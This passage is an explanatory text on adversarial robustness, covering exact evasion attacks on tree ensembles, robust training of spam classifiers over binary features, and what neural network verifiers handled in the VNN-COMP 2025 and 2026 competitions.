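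The solution is p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, a change of just over 0.5. The solution is exact because the score stays the same while a feature moves within the gap between two neighbouring thresholds, so only a finite number of positions matter.

Real ensembles add the conditions that exactly one leaf of each tree is active and that the threshold comparisons are consistent. For example, a feature below 1 must also be below 1.5. This problem is NP-complete too, but the solver worked on ordinary models, including one with 1,000 trees.

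Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked 100 images that all of them classified correctly. The random forest and the boosted trees had test errors of 0.20% and 0.25%, yet they were the easiest to evade whether the changes were measured in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The linear classifiers had errors of 1.5% but needed larger changes.

The comparison with the linear classifiers is sound because the attacks on both were exact. The attacks on the neural network and the RBF-kernel SVM used only approximate searches, mainly gradient descent, so the true smallest changes that evade these two classifiers may be smaller than reported. It is therefore less certain that the SVM is the hardest classifier to evade.

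The same asymmetry applies to Kantchelian and colleagues' defence, which adds adversarial examples to the training data each time a new tree is fitted. The solver had not finished with the hardened model after a day, so they report the smallest changes it found in an hour. Under ℓ0, these were larger than for any other model, but smaller ones may exist. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they were smaller than the proven optimum for the original trees. Running the solver for longer could not have made them larger, so the defence did make the trees more vulnerable under these norms.

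The tree results show the difference between a solver's limits and the formulation's limits. A zero gradient stops a gradient solver, but the problem, with the same objective and the same allowed changes, is still well defined and sometimes solvable. An exact solver still has the limits of the formulation. For instance, a certificate for a small ℓ∞ ball does not cover a rotated photograph. The evaluator can choose another Φ(x), as long as the solver can express it. The method of Tjeng and colleagues can handle any union of flat-sided regions. An integer program can also enforce some rules that are awkward for gradient attacks, such as requiring exactly one of several category features to equal 1.

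### Binary features and the defender's problem

When features can only be 0 or 1, finding the attack that takes the least effort can be hard even on a linear classifier. Suppose a message scores 5.5 and the attacker must bring the score below 0. Adding one word would lower the score by 5 and take 4 units of effort, while adding either of two other words would lower it by 3 and take 3 units. An attacker who always picks the word with the largest reduction per unit of effort adds the first word, then needs another, and uses 7 units in total. Adding only the other two words would have taken 6. In general, this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) cites an algorithm by Lowd and Meek that never uses more than twice the minimum effort when the classifier is linear and the total effort is the sum of the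 effort for each change.

Li and Vorobeychik use an integer program to choose the classifier instead of the attack. They seek the linear classifier with the lowest training loss after every attacker has made their best response. In principle, the program needs conditions for every possible message, and 30 binary features allow about a billion messages. They therefore start with a few attacks, solve the program, compute new attacks on the resulting classifier, add those and repeat. To limit the number of attackers, they also group the malicious examples into 100 clusters.

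The solution they describe as optimal is optimal only for the clustered attackers, and only if the attacks added along the way are optimal too. In practice, those attacks are often approximate. The method is also slow, and Li and colleagues put the limit of an earlier version at 10 to 30 features.

A simpler method is to train a classifier, attack it, add the successful examples to the training data and repeat until no new ones appear. Li and colleagues prove that the final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest loss any classifier could achieve against this attacker. On spam data with 30 features, the method did almost as well as the integer program and ran much faster. However, the proof covers only attackers who use the same attack as the training did, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a real attacker finds better solutions.

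### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares current verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen. α,β-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound, won both years. The 2026 edition had 3,618 instances, each a question about one or more networks with a time limit. The table gives four of the tests.

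| Networks | Parameters | Allowed changes | Time per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges for 5 inputs | About 2 minutes on average |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the image | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 20 minutes on average |

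Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since a question about a single pixel can be easy even for a huge network. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy, and their budget is 1/255, compared with the 8/255 common in attacks on CIFAR-10. Verifiers therefore can't yet replace attacks for most of the networks and budgets that evaluators care about.

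The organisers of some of the competition's tests remove easy inputs, so the share of instances solved would not measure how many ordinary inputs remain undecided. For the transformers, they left out every image that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps and every image that a simple verifier could certify, so only images in the gap between the two bounds remained.

Certificates are also harder to check than attacks. If two tools disagree, the tool claiming a violation must produce an input that causes it, and the judges run the network on that input. A correct answer earns 10 points, an undecided one earns nothing, and a wrong one loses 150. About 18% of instances in the CIFAR-100 test have known adversarial examples, to expose tools that claim to have proved something false. One entrant, SobolBox, declares some properties true when sampling and optimisation fail to find a violation,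 which its developer acknowledges isn't sound.

Rounding can make results ambiguous even for sound methods, because most verifiers work with exact real numbers while networks run in finite precision. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it under the competition's rules. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the judges compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the example gets its points, but the example doesn't count against a tool that claimed to prove the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because an input extremely close to the decision boundary can still receive different labels on different systems.
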